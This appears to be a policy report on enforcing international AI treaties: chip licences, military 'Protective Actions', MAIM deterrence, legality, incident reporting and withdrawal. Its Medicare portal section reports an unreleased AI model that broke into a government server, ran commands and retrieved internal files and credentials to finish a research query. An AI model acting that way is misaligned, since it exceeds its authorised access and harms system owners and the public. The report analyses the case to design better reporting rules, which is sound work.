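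Countries can also use licences for purposes other than enforcing the cap. If Corvia's banks need Arden's signature to keep running, Arden can threaten to withhold it in a dispute about fishing rights. The agreement could forbid countries from withholding signatures without a finding of breach, but Arden would still be technically able to do so. Requiring several signatures makes it harder for a single country to coerce another, and letting unlicensed chips run slowly would limit the harm. At 1% of normal speed, 100,000 chips would do the work of 1,000. That would be enough to keep some essential services going, but also enough to reach the cap in a month.

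China is already suspicious of much milder features. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the Chinese cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia over whether location tools could give the United States secret access to computers. Nvidia denies that they could. No defence ministry would willingly run its air defences on chips that a rival can turn off. But if the agreement exempted military chips, a government could hide a forbidden project among them. Hardware locks therefore seem most realistic for civilian data centres in countries that already rely on imported chips.

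### Article XII of the MIRI draft

If there is no lock, or Corvia has broken it, Article XII of the MIRI draft provides for "Protective Actions". These include seizing chips, disabling facilities, and launching cyberattacks on AI projects or military strikes on hardware. Under several conditions, a party may take them against any state or other actor, including one outside the agreement.

The acting party needs credible evidence that the target is carrying out, or imminently intends to carry out, activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the agreement. A Corvian run of 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would break the cap, but Arden would also need evidence that the run was aimed at superintelligence. The draft does not define credible evidence or require anyone else to approve the decision. Arden can therefore bomb a Corvian data centre on its own judgment, even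 though it needs the Executive Council's consensus to send inspectors there.

Force must be a last resort. Unless there is an emergency or time is short, a party must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. But sanctions work slowly compared with AI training, so a government could usually claim that time was short.

The action must also be necessary and proportionate. Cutting a data centre's power cable would be easier to justify than bombing the building, if it stopped the work for long enough. The acting party must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves it a lot of discretion. It may not use the threat of superintelligence as an excuse to take territory, replace a government or pursue wider military aims.

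When it acts, or as soon as security permits, the party must publish a statement that explains why it is acting, identifies the activities and assets it is targeting, and commits it to stop when stated conditions are met. This gives Corvia a way to end the attack. Arden must stop if the coalition certifies that the work has ceased, if inspectors confirm that Corvia has surrendered or destroyed the relevant chips, or if Arden itself decides that the threat is over.

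Other parties agree not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation, and not to respond with sanctions or reprisals. As worded, this promise also covers Corvia if it is a party, though it is hard to believe Corvia would keep it. The promise would matter more for Corvia's allies, who might otherwise feel obliged to help it retaliate.

The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards. If it finds an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond as it would to any other violation, for example by calling for sanctions. Here too, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

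### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states will sabotage one another's AI projects even without an agreement. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that a country has reason to fear a rival's race to superintelligence because the rival could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They therefore expect the country to disable the project before it succeeds, and they think neither side will try for a monopoly because each knows the other would respond this way.

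In the repeated game, sabotaging a cheater's AI project before it succeeds would remove the advantage of a decisive lead. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this works only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to sabotage it. The paper describes escalating measures, from cyberattacks and corrupting models to destroying data centres or parts of the chip supply chain, and suggests that a standoff based on such threats may arise by default.

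Progress in AI may be harder to detect than a nuclear launch because the most important advances may be in software. A satellite can show that a data centre has grown, but not that researchers inside have found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that states would have trouble agreeing on where the line was and knowing when a rival was about to cross it.

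The ability to sabotage may not last either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that companies and governments may eventually protect their projects well enough to defeat cyberattacks and saboteurs. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. At RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. MAIM threatens a state for building something at home, rather than for launching an attack, as mutual assured destruction does.

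MAIM has the advantage of not requiring Washington and Beijing to agree on a treaty first. It may also describe what they would do in a crisis, whatever they had signed. But under Article XII, Corvia would at least know which activities could bring an attack and how to end one, whereas under MAIM it would have to guess and might respond by hiding its projects better.

### Whether the attack would be lawful

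Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack, but Article XII of the MIRI draft still cites Article 51, on the grounds that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party and might have to be stopped before it exists.

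Some governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. The traditional standard comes from correspondence between the United States and Britain after British forces destroyed an American ship, the *Caroline*, in 1837. Under that standard, the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A data centre that might produce a dangerous model in two years falls far short of this.

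Supporters of Article XII could reply that imminence should depend on the last chance to act. If a finished superintelligence could disarm everyone else, that chance might come months before it harmed anyone. Britain's attorney general accepted a related point about terrorism in 2017, saying that a state may consider whether it will have another opportunity to prevent an attack. But terrorists usually intend to attack someone, whereas Corvia might want only a more profitable company. A rule this loose would also let China bomb American data centres today if it sincerely feared what the companies there were building.

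Past practice does not help the drafters much. Israel claimed self-defence when it destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The legality of the American strikes on Iran in 2025 remains disputed. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* concludes that the strikes had no legal basis. It bases this on the findings of inspectors and US intelligence, and on President Trump's comments about the prospects for a deal.

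Corvia's membership improves the legal case somewhat, because it has consented to Article XII. If its government asks Arden to disable a rogue company's cluster, Arden is not using force against Corvia. It is less clear that consent given in a treaty years earlier is enough, particularly if Corvia's government objects at the time. The African Union's members gave the Union a right in advance to intervene in cases such as genocide, though lawyers dispute whether it could use force without the Security Council's authorization. The Union's members also decide together whether to intervene, whereas Article XII lets one party act alone.

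States also cannot consent by treaty to break a peremptory norm, a rule that states collectively accept as allowing no exceptions. The prohibition of aggression is one of the clearest examples. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty that conflicts with such a norm when it is concluded is void, and under Article 44 the parties cannot drop the offending clause and keep the rest. If a court read Article XII as permitting aggression, the whole treaty would therefore be void, including the training cap. A court would probably avoid this by reading Article XII as allowing only the force that the Charter already allows, but then Article XII would add no legal right to attack.

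The parties' promise not to regard a Protective Action as aggression cannot settle whether it is aggression, because the law decides that. They could lawfully promise not to impose sanctions in response. They could also consent in advance to hardware licences, since switching off chips under an agreed procedure is not force. Being able to consent in advance is a considerable advantage of building enforcement into the hardware.

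A state that never joined has accepted neither the cap nor the risk of attack. If Dunmore stays outside, it breaks no promise by training a larger model, and a treaty among other states cannot remove its protection under the Charter. Scher and colleagues note that the Security Council penalised North Korea in 2006, after it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the resolution imposed sanctions without authorising force. To use force against Dunmore, the parties would need either the Council's authorisation or a genuine case of self-defence.

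In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening to use force is unlawful if using it would be. This creates a separate legal problem for MAIM, because most of its deterrent effect comes from public threats of force.

### What the attack on Osirak achieved

In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a research reactor that Iraq had bought from France. Braut-Hegghammer reassessed the strike in *Revisiting Osirak*, using new Iraqi sources. She found that it triggered a secret nuclear weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower route to a weapon. Ten years after the strike, Iraq was close to being able to build one.

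The political scientist Dan Reiter was more critical, arguing that the attack did not substantially delay Iraq's nuclear program and may have sped it up. Arms Control Wonk (2005) checked his sources and agreed. The reactor was badly suited to making plutonium, and inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt to use it for weapons. USC Dornsife adds that France had promised to shut the reactor down if that happened. On this view, Israel destroyed a reactor that outsiders could monitor, and Iraq moved the work to hidden sites.

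The National Interest's *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear* notes that the attack on Iraq's reactor gained a better reputation after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, when few governments regretted that Iraq lacked the reactor. The weapons program effectively ended only with the 1991 Gulf War.

### What the attacks on Iran achieved

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Officials soon gave very different estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme. The table combines estimates from the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* with a later Reuters report, as summarised in JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026).

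| Who made the estimate | When | Effect of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | Set back Iran's ability to build a weapon by "many years" |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US Director of National Intelligence | June 2025 | Iran would need "years" to rebuild its three main sites |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | June 2025 | Iran could resume enrichment in a "matter of months" |
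| Pentagon | July 2025 | A delay of "one to two years" |
| US intelligence, according to Reuters' sources | May 2026 | Time needed for a weapon rose from 3–6 months to about 9–12 |

The officials' assessments differ partly because they were measuring different things. Iran could run a few machines again long before it rebuilt a whole plant. Grossi also told CBS that Iran still had the knowledge and industry it needed (Michigan Public, 2025). According to the intelligence estimate, the attacks added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a weapon if it rushed. Iran was no closer in May 2026 than it had been just after the strikes, so the delay in calendar time was longer, although nobody outside Iran knows how hard it was trying.

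The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the estimate did not change. Bulin, covering the same Reuters report for the Ukrainian site Babel, explains that the remaining problem was Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Some American officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, argued that the war had still reduced the threat by destroying air defences that would have protected Iran if it later rushed to build a bomb.

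The attacks made the program much harder to observe. Before June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. In November 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the stock was still unaccounted for and that inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites. According to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026), Iran declared another enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing stopped them. They still do not know exactly where the plant is.

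Force did not make Iran give way either. In July 2026, US intelligence judged that continued strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026).

A data centre is an easier target than an enrichment plant inside a mountain. It needs a lot of power and cooling, and bombing it would not release radiation. The danger of a release led the IAEA to say nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. If Corvia had no advanced factories and the embargo held, it could not rebuild the chips from its own knowledge. But a finished model, like the missing uranium, might survive the attack, because Corvia could keep a copy on a portable drive in another city.

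The delay would also depend on the size of the project. An attack would have to leave Corvia with fewer than about 80 chips to keep it from doing 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the next year, but could leave it with almost 80,000 and still prevent a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Bombing is therefore an impractical way to enforce the cap, but it might substantially delay a project that needed enormous computation.

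### False alarms and escalation

Arden could attack the wrong building. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, claiming that a soil sample linked it to nerve gas. The factory had been making medicines, and independent experts later questioned the evidence. A data centre would be at least as easy to misjudge from outside.

Even good intelligence produces many false alarms when real violations are rare. Suppose that one of 200 large data centres hides a forbidden project, and that Arden's methods detect a real project 90% of the time but wrongly flag 5% of innocent sites. They would flag about ten innocent sites and probably the guilty one, so a flagged site would have only an 8% chance of being guilty. If a second, independent check with the same accuracy also flagged the site, the chance would rise to 62%, and a third would raise it to 97%. In practice the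 checks might share the same mistake. Arden should therefore want inspectors inside before it considers an attack, and Corvia should want them there if it is innocent.

The target may also retaliate. The February 2026 attack on Iran killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing on Israel and several Arab countries, and the fighting stopped tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried almost a fifth of the world's oil exports. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would hit a country with nuclear weapons, whose leaders might fear that more attacks were coming. A published promise to destroy only AI hardware could reassure them, but they would have to believe it within minutes.

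Scher and colleagues reply that governments that understood the danger would use force to protect themselves even if the treaty left it out. Many agreements leave that possibility unstated, but Scher and colleagues think an explicit warning makes violations less likely and stated limits make the right to act harder to misuse. Corvia has less reason to start a secret superintelligence project if it knows the project would bring an attack, and more reason to stop if it knows that stopping would end the attack.

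Explicit permission could also make it easier for a government to decide to attack. A government that wanted to bomb a rival for other reasons could cite Article XII, publish the required statement and tell its allies that they had promised not to object. The limits would restrain it only if someone else applied them. Before any action against a party, the agreement could require inspectors to confirm the violation, or it could treat an attempt to keep them out as grounds for immediate penalties short of force. An accused state would then have a way to prove its innocence before anyone attacked it.

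## What keeps states sharing test results and incident reports

An agreement to share incident reports needs different enforcement from a cap on training. A state breaks a sharing agreement by staying silent, and its partners may never notice. The partners also mostly learn of accidents from the state that had them, so if they punish that state for what its report reveals, it has a reason not to send the next one.

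### When a government would rather stay silent

Suppose an honest report costs Corvia c, which includes embarrassment, lost sales and any penalty for the accident itself. If Corvia hides the accident, there is a chance p that the others find out anyway. Corvia then pays c plus an extra penalty, s, for hiding it. Reporting is at least as good as hiding when c ≤ p(c + s), or

s ≥ c(1 − p)/p.

If other states would discover one in five hidden accidents, the penalty for hiding one must be at least four times the cost of reporting it. If they would discover half, the penalty only has to equal that cost. Harsher penalties for accidents raise the cost of reporting, so the penalty for hiding them must rise too.

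It can be suspicious for a country to report no accidents if accidents are common. If Corvia's companies normally had four reportable accidents a year, at random times, the chance of a year with none to report would be about 2%. If they normally had one, the chance would be 37%, and the chance of three such years in a row would be 5%. A country with several large developers should therefore expect questions if it never reports anything, but others can infer very little from a small country's silence.

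### Notifying, answering and giving access

A duty to notify requires Corvia to report an accident without being asked. This duty is the hardest to check, because the other states can check it only if they learn of the accident some other way. They must then also establish when Corvia knew, and the company's own logs and messages may be the only evidence.

If Corvia has a duty to answer questions, Arden can at least see whether it replied on time. The reply may be false, but a specific false statement is riskier for Corvia than silence, because later evidence can contradict it. A duty to give access to logs, staff or the model is the easiest to check, because a refusal is immediately obvious. It is also the most intrusive, and the two main precedents do not include it.

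| Duty | Nuclear accidents (1986 convention) | Disease outbreaks (2005 regulations) |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | "Forthwith" | Within 24 hours of assessing the event |
| Answer questions | Promptly, as far as reasonably practicable | First reply within 24 hours |
| Give access | No duty | Only if the state agrees |

An agreement can require a report every three months, even when nothing has happened. Corvia would then have to state that it had no accidents rather than stay silent. Its partners could check that statement more easily than silence, and hold Corvia to it.

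### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Moscow did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Sweden had asked for an explanation. In September, governments adopted a convention on early notification. It took effect on 27 October, thirty days after three states had consented, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

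The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986; full text from the Centre for International Law) covers accidents at private companies as well as government sites. A party must tell the states that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must send further details as the emergency develops, which it may give in confidence. Each party must also keep a contact point available at all times. The convention sets no penalty for failing to report. A dispute still unresolved after a year can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins.

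Few accidents since then have clearly tested the convention. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. French and German experts traced it to the southern Urals, and later research pointed to Russia's Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied an accident at Mayak, and no state has accepted responsibility. The convention requires states to report only releases that could matter for another state's radiological safety. The levels in Europe were harmless, so Russia could have argued that it owed no warning even if Mayak was the source.

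Outside detection forced the Soviet Union to acknowledge the Chernobyl accident in 1986, but it did not get an admission in 2017. It is likely to be weaker for AI, since the evidence that an agent broke into a computer is mostly in the logs of the developer and the victim, and there is no radioactive cloud for neighbouring countries to measure. Under the nuclear convention, a party without nuclear activities that borders a nuclear state outside the convention can ask the IAEA to help it set up radiation monitoring. This provision is worth copying in an AI agreement, which could help countries without large AI companies detect agents in their government systems.

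### Late warnings of disease

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised the International Health Regulations in 2005, after China had concealed the early spread of SARS. The new rules took effect in June 2007 and cover 196 states. A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. A slow assessment can therefore delay the report without the state missing the deadline.

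The WHO can act on news reports and other unofficial sources without waiting for the government. It can ask the state to confirm them, and share what it has with other countries if the state refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough. On 31 December 2019, it learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked China for information on 1 January and received a reply on 3 January, a day late under the 24-hour rule. Without its power to act on unofficial reports, the WHO might have waited longer.

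The WHO can also publicise a country's failure to answer. In September 2019, it said that Tanzania had not provided requested details about suspected Ebola cases. Tanzania denied having any Ebola and objected to the statement. Neighbouring countries at least learned from the statement that they could not rely on Tanzania's official account.

Reporting promptly can hurt the country that reports. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and within days Britain, the EU, the United States and others restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the restrictions punished the country for its ability to detect new variants. The International Health Regulations require a scientific justification for restrictions that go beyond the WHO's advice, but they set no penalty for countries that impose them without one.

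### What continued after the United States left the WHO

President Trump ordered the American withdrawal from the WHO in January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the cooperation stopped earlier. Within days of the order, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, told its staff to stop working with the WHO. American funding also ended well before membership did.

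Laboratories in over 130 countries collect influenza data from patients and send samples to seven larger laboratories, including the CDC's. The WHO pays for shipping. NPR's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026) reports that shipments fell in 2025 after US funding stopped. Wealthier countries contributed their own money, and the laboratories made extra efforts. A WHO official said that the number of virus samples shared then rose.

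The CDC also kept sharing its own data. In February 2026, a month after the exit, its scientists joined by video when about 50 specialists met in Istanbul to choose the strains for the next flu vaccine. The American health department said the scientists would contribute surveillance data and expertise, and that their participation did not change the decision to leave.

This is encouraging, but flu is an easy case. The United States needs a good vaccine whatever it thinks of the WHO, and routine flu data seldom embarrasses anyone. The network has also had more than half a century to build trust, as WHO's *Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS)* notes. Its treatment of the United States suggests that a network will rarely shut out a large contributor whose information it needs. Washington is less certain to report a dangerous outbreak at home promptly, since its duties under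 the regulations came with WHO membership and a non-member has to accept them separately.

### Making it worthwhile to report

Reserving shared information for contributors can discourage free riding. But if Arden withheld an urgent warning about a fault because Corvia had not filed its own reports, the fault might spread through Corvia and back to Arden. A safer rule would send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve detailed analysis, test methods and seats in joint exercises for contributors. Contributors also have to get something they value. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's network in 2007, complaining that foreign companies would turn them into vaccines it could not afford. In 2011, WHO members agreed that companies using the network would help cover its costs and provide vaccines or other benefits.

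Confidentiality gives states less to lose from reporting and keeps attackers from learning of a weakness before anyone has fixed it. But it can also protect a government from embarrassment it deserves. An agreement could keep reports confidential for a fixed period, after which the treaty body would publish the lessons without the sensitive technical details.

Protection from blame has long worked in aviation. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers since 1976. The US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. Australia adopted a related idea for cyberattacks in 2024. Computer Weekly's *Australia bolsters cyber defences with security bill* explains that the government limits how its agencies can use what companies tell them, because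 some companies feared that regulators or police would use it against them. The law firm Ashurst warned that these limits would not necessarily prevent a criminal investigation. Australia also created a review board that examines major incidents without assigning fault and can compel companies to provide information if they refuse a voluntary request, according to Mondaq's *Australia introduces comprehensive cyber security legislation*.

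Peer review checks whether a country could detect and report an incident. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, parties report on their nuclear plants every three years and ask questions about each other's reports. Drills can test the reporting system more directly. The IAEA sends test messages to national contact points to see how they respond, and an AI body could do the same at night.

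Publishing the names of countries that have not reported is easy but has limited effect. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have promised since the 1980s to submit annual information on their laboratories and disease outbreaks. In most years fewer than half did so, although the list of those that submitted is public. Many countries probably lacked the staff or didn't think the reports mattered, so offers of help might get more of them to report than criticism would.

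### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an unreleased model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays the company's account. The model had trouble finding the figure, so it broke into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed individual medical records.

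Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. Australian dates make it easy to tell the delays apart.

| Delay | Dates in 2026 | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI recorded it | 19 June–12 August | 54 | Better monitoring by OpenAI |
| From OpenAI's record to its email | 12 August–10 September | 29 | A deadline for notifying Australia |
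| From the email until the portal went offline | 10–15 September | 5 | A contact point with staff at all hours |
| Until the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute knew | 15–19 September | 4 | A duty to pass warnings on within government |

OpenAI said it spent the time between discovering and reporting the incident "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australia already requires larger businesses to report ransoms paid to hackers within 72 hours. A duty to report this incident by the same deadline, counted from 12 August, would have brought the warning 26 days earlier and removed most of the delay.

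A quick report will often be incomplete, but OpenAI's email was not fully accurate even with the extra time. OpenAI wrote in it that the company had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its 28 September statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A sensible rule would require a brief first warning within days, then corrections as the company learns more, as the nuclear convention does.

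OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said staff checked the inbox only once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. If an agreement had required Australia to give its partners a contact point like those in the nuclear convention, OpenAI would have had a better place to send the warning.

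No multilateral AI agreement required anyone to warn Australia. A treaty modelled on the nuclear convention would have required the United States to do so, because OpenAI is under its jurisdiction. But Washington could have passed on only what OpenAI had told it. California, where OpenAI is based, gives AI developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably would not have applied to this incident. Warnings would arrive faster if each party required its companies to warn the affected government directly and send a copy to their own. The home government would still answer to its treaty partners if a company failed to give the warning.

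It would also owe answers to follow-up questions. Australia's parliament had to get such answers from OpenAI itself. The company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, but not its chief executive, Sam Altman, to a hearing in Sydney on 6 October (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

A treaty that covered only serious incidents might also have missed the Medicare case, even though other governments would want to know that an agent looking for health statistics had broken into a government server. Australian officials rated the incident "low impact", and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called its direct implications minor. In September, he and 21 other leaders signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, asking governments to share reports of serious incidents. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity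 and accountability?* notes that the United States and China did not sign. An agreement could require companies to tell victims about any unauthorised access, and governments to warn one another only about more serious or unusual cases.

Australia plans to fine companies that do not notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Romanian article *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both told Australia's parliament that they support mandatory reporting. A fine that grew with each day of delay after 12 August would have given OpenAI a reason to send its email sooner. It would have done nothing about the 54 days before that date, and might discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the break-in by reviewing billions of past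 runs, which it could have chosen not to do. Companies should therefore also have a duty to monitor their agents and keep the logs. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the break-in and alerted staff.

The government is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. This could make companies more careful, but it also makes admitting an incident riskier. An official review recommended exploring protections for those who report incidents and near misses. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government's announcement did not address limits on how it could use the reports. A company will want to know before it reports an incident whether the report could be used as evidence against it.

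Trade sanctions on the United States would have been out of proportion to a month's delay by one company, and Australia could hardly have afforded them. Public criticism cost less and seems to have had some effect. On 28 September, within days of Albanese's complaint, OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and promised changes. But Albanese could criticise the delay only because OpenAI had eventually reported the incident.

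### Comparing test results without a leading state

When a state stops sharing test results, other countries lose less on models already on the market, which they can test themselves, than on models not yet released. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. If the United States left the network of testing institutes, the other members would lose its staff, its knowledge of weapons and its independent check on their results. They could keep early access to American models only through their own arrangements with the companies.

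The US government could interfere even with tests that foreign institutes run on American models over the internet. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that users could get around the models' safeguards. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. A foreign institute testing either model over the internet would have lost access too.

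The remaining members could still compare their results with American ones if both sides tested a common reference model. An open-weight model is best for this, because anyone can download and keep an identical copy. The network used one, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in its first joint exercise in 2024.

Suppose each side gives the reference model 200 tasks, picked at random from the same pool. The remaining members measure a success rate of 40% and the Americans 50%, perhaps because the Americans give the model better tools. If the Americans then report 70% for a new model that the others can't test, the others might subtract the ten-point gap and estimate that they would have measured 60%. But with so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from almost zero to about 20 points, so their own result could have been anywhere from 50% to 70%. With 2,000 tasks each, the range would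 narrow to roughly 57–63%.

This correction assumes that the American tools help both models equally, which may be wrong if the new model is much better at using them. The reference model also becomes less useful with age, because if it fails every hard task, its scores can't show differences between the two sides' methods. The Americans would have to keep publishing their results and enough detail about how they got them. The Paris Call's signatories intend to develop a standard format for comparing risk assessments, which Global News says would make companies' cryptic warnings easier to interpret. But a shared format would not oblige a government to accept another country's results.

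## Withdrawal

A government that no longer wants to keep an AI agreement can leave openly instead of cheating. If it follows the exit rules, it does not breach the agreement. But the other parties need time to adjust, and they will want to know what the departing state can do once it is no longer bound.

### Leaving a treaty that has no exit clause

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention lets a party leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Arden, Belmark, Corvia and Dunmore can therefore write any exit rule, including one that forbids exit, and still agree unanimously to release Corvia later.

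If a treaty has no rule on withdrawal, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that its parties may not leave. A state that wants to leave can overcome the presumption by showing that the parties meant to allow exit, or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must then give at least twelve months' notice. According to *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012), it is an open question whether this rule also binds states outside the Convention, such as the United States.

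The lawyers who drafted the rule disagreed about which treaties imply a right to leave. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, proposed that states could leave commercial treaties and treaties on technical cooperation, but not treaties of peace or disarmament. The final text left out this distinction, but governments would probably argue about AI treaties in similar terms. A pact to share test methods or incident reports looks like technical cooperation, so Corvia could probably leave it on a year's notice. A cap on training looks more like disarmament, so Corvia might have no right to leave it. If one treaty contained both, Corvia could not drop the cap and keep receiving incident reports, because the Vienna Convention presumes that a state leaves the whole treaty or none of it.

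North Korea tested Article 56 in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN committee that supervises the covenant replied that the omission was deliberate, since other human rights treaties of the period had such clauses. The UN Secretary-General considered that North Korea needed the consent of every other party, which Denmark refused to give. North Korea seems to have accepted that it was still a party, because it submitted an overdue report under the covenant in 2000, but the report is little evidence that it treated its citizens any better.

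Article 70 frees a departing state from future duties, but the state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving, including during the notice period. When Trinidad and Tobago left the American Convention on Human Rights in 1999, the Inter-American Commission kept its power to hear complaints about earlier violations. But a state such as Arden may have no court to hear its claim for compensation, and compensation would not remove a forbidden model.

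### Who judges a state's supreme interests

Most exit clauses do not require a party to give a reason for leaving. Helfer describes the usual notice as a letter of two or three paragraphs. Many arms control treaties, however, allow a party to leave only if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and they usually require it to say what the events were.

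The departing state decides for itself whether it meets this test, so the test is less strict than it sounds. If Dunmore stayed outside the cap and started building a huge data centre, Corvia could reasonably call that an extraordinary event. But the clause would also leave the decision to Corvia if it cited a quarrel with Arden over fishing rights, which has nothing to do with AI. The other parties could argue that Corvia had not acted in good faith. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) lists good faith among the limits on a state's right to leave, but there would seldom be anyone to rule on the point.

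The required statement is still useful because it gives the other parties something to answer, and perhaps to fix. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) uses the traditional clause, with a statement of reasons and six months' notice. Negotiators could also require the parties to meet once one of them gives notice, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did. After Japan gave notice in December 1934, the parties met in London, and those that stayed in the talks agreed on the weaker naval treaty of 1936.

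### The record of treaty exits

States leave treaties more often than lawyers used to assume. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Only 191 of 5,416 treaties (3.5%) had lost a member this way, with an average of about eight withdrawals each. The number of withdrawals rose over the decades, but so did the number of states and treaties, and the rate of withdrawal stayed roughly level or fell slightly.

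The count leaves out treaties with no exit clause and notices that states retracted before they took effect, so it cannot show whether strict exit rules keep states from leaving. It also gives an obscure labour convention the same weight as a nuclear treaty, so individual arms control cases are more useful for AI agreements.

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after international inspectors demanded access to two sites it had not declared. The treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before that period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of its original notice remained. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect but has no provision for pausing one, so the better view is that a new three-month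 period began. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, many other parties still do not recognise the withdrawal.

The argument over dates made little practical difference, because three more months of legal membership would not have stopped North Korea from building a bomb. It already had a reactor and some 8,000 spent fuel rods. In December 2002 it removed the inspectors' seals and cameras from both, then expelled the inspectors. It extracted plutonium from the rods and tested a bomb in October 2006.

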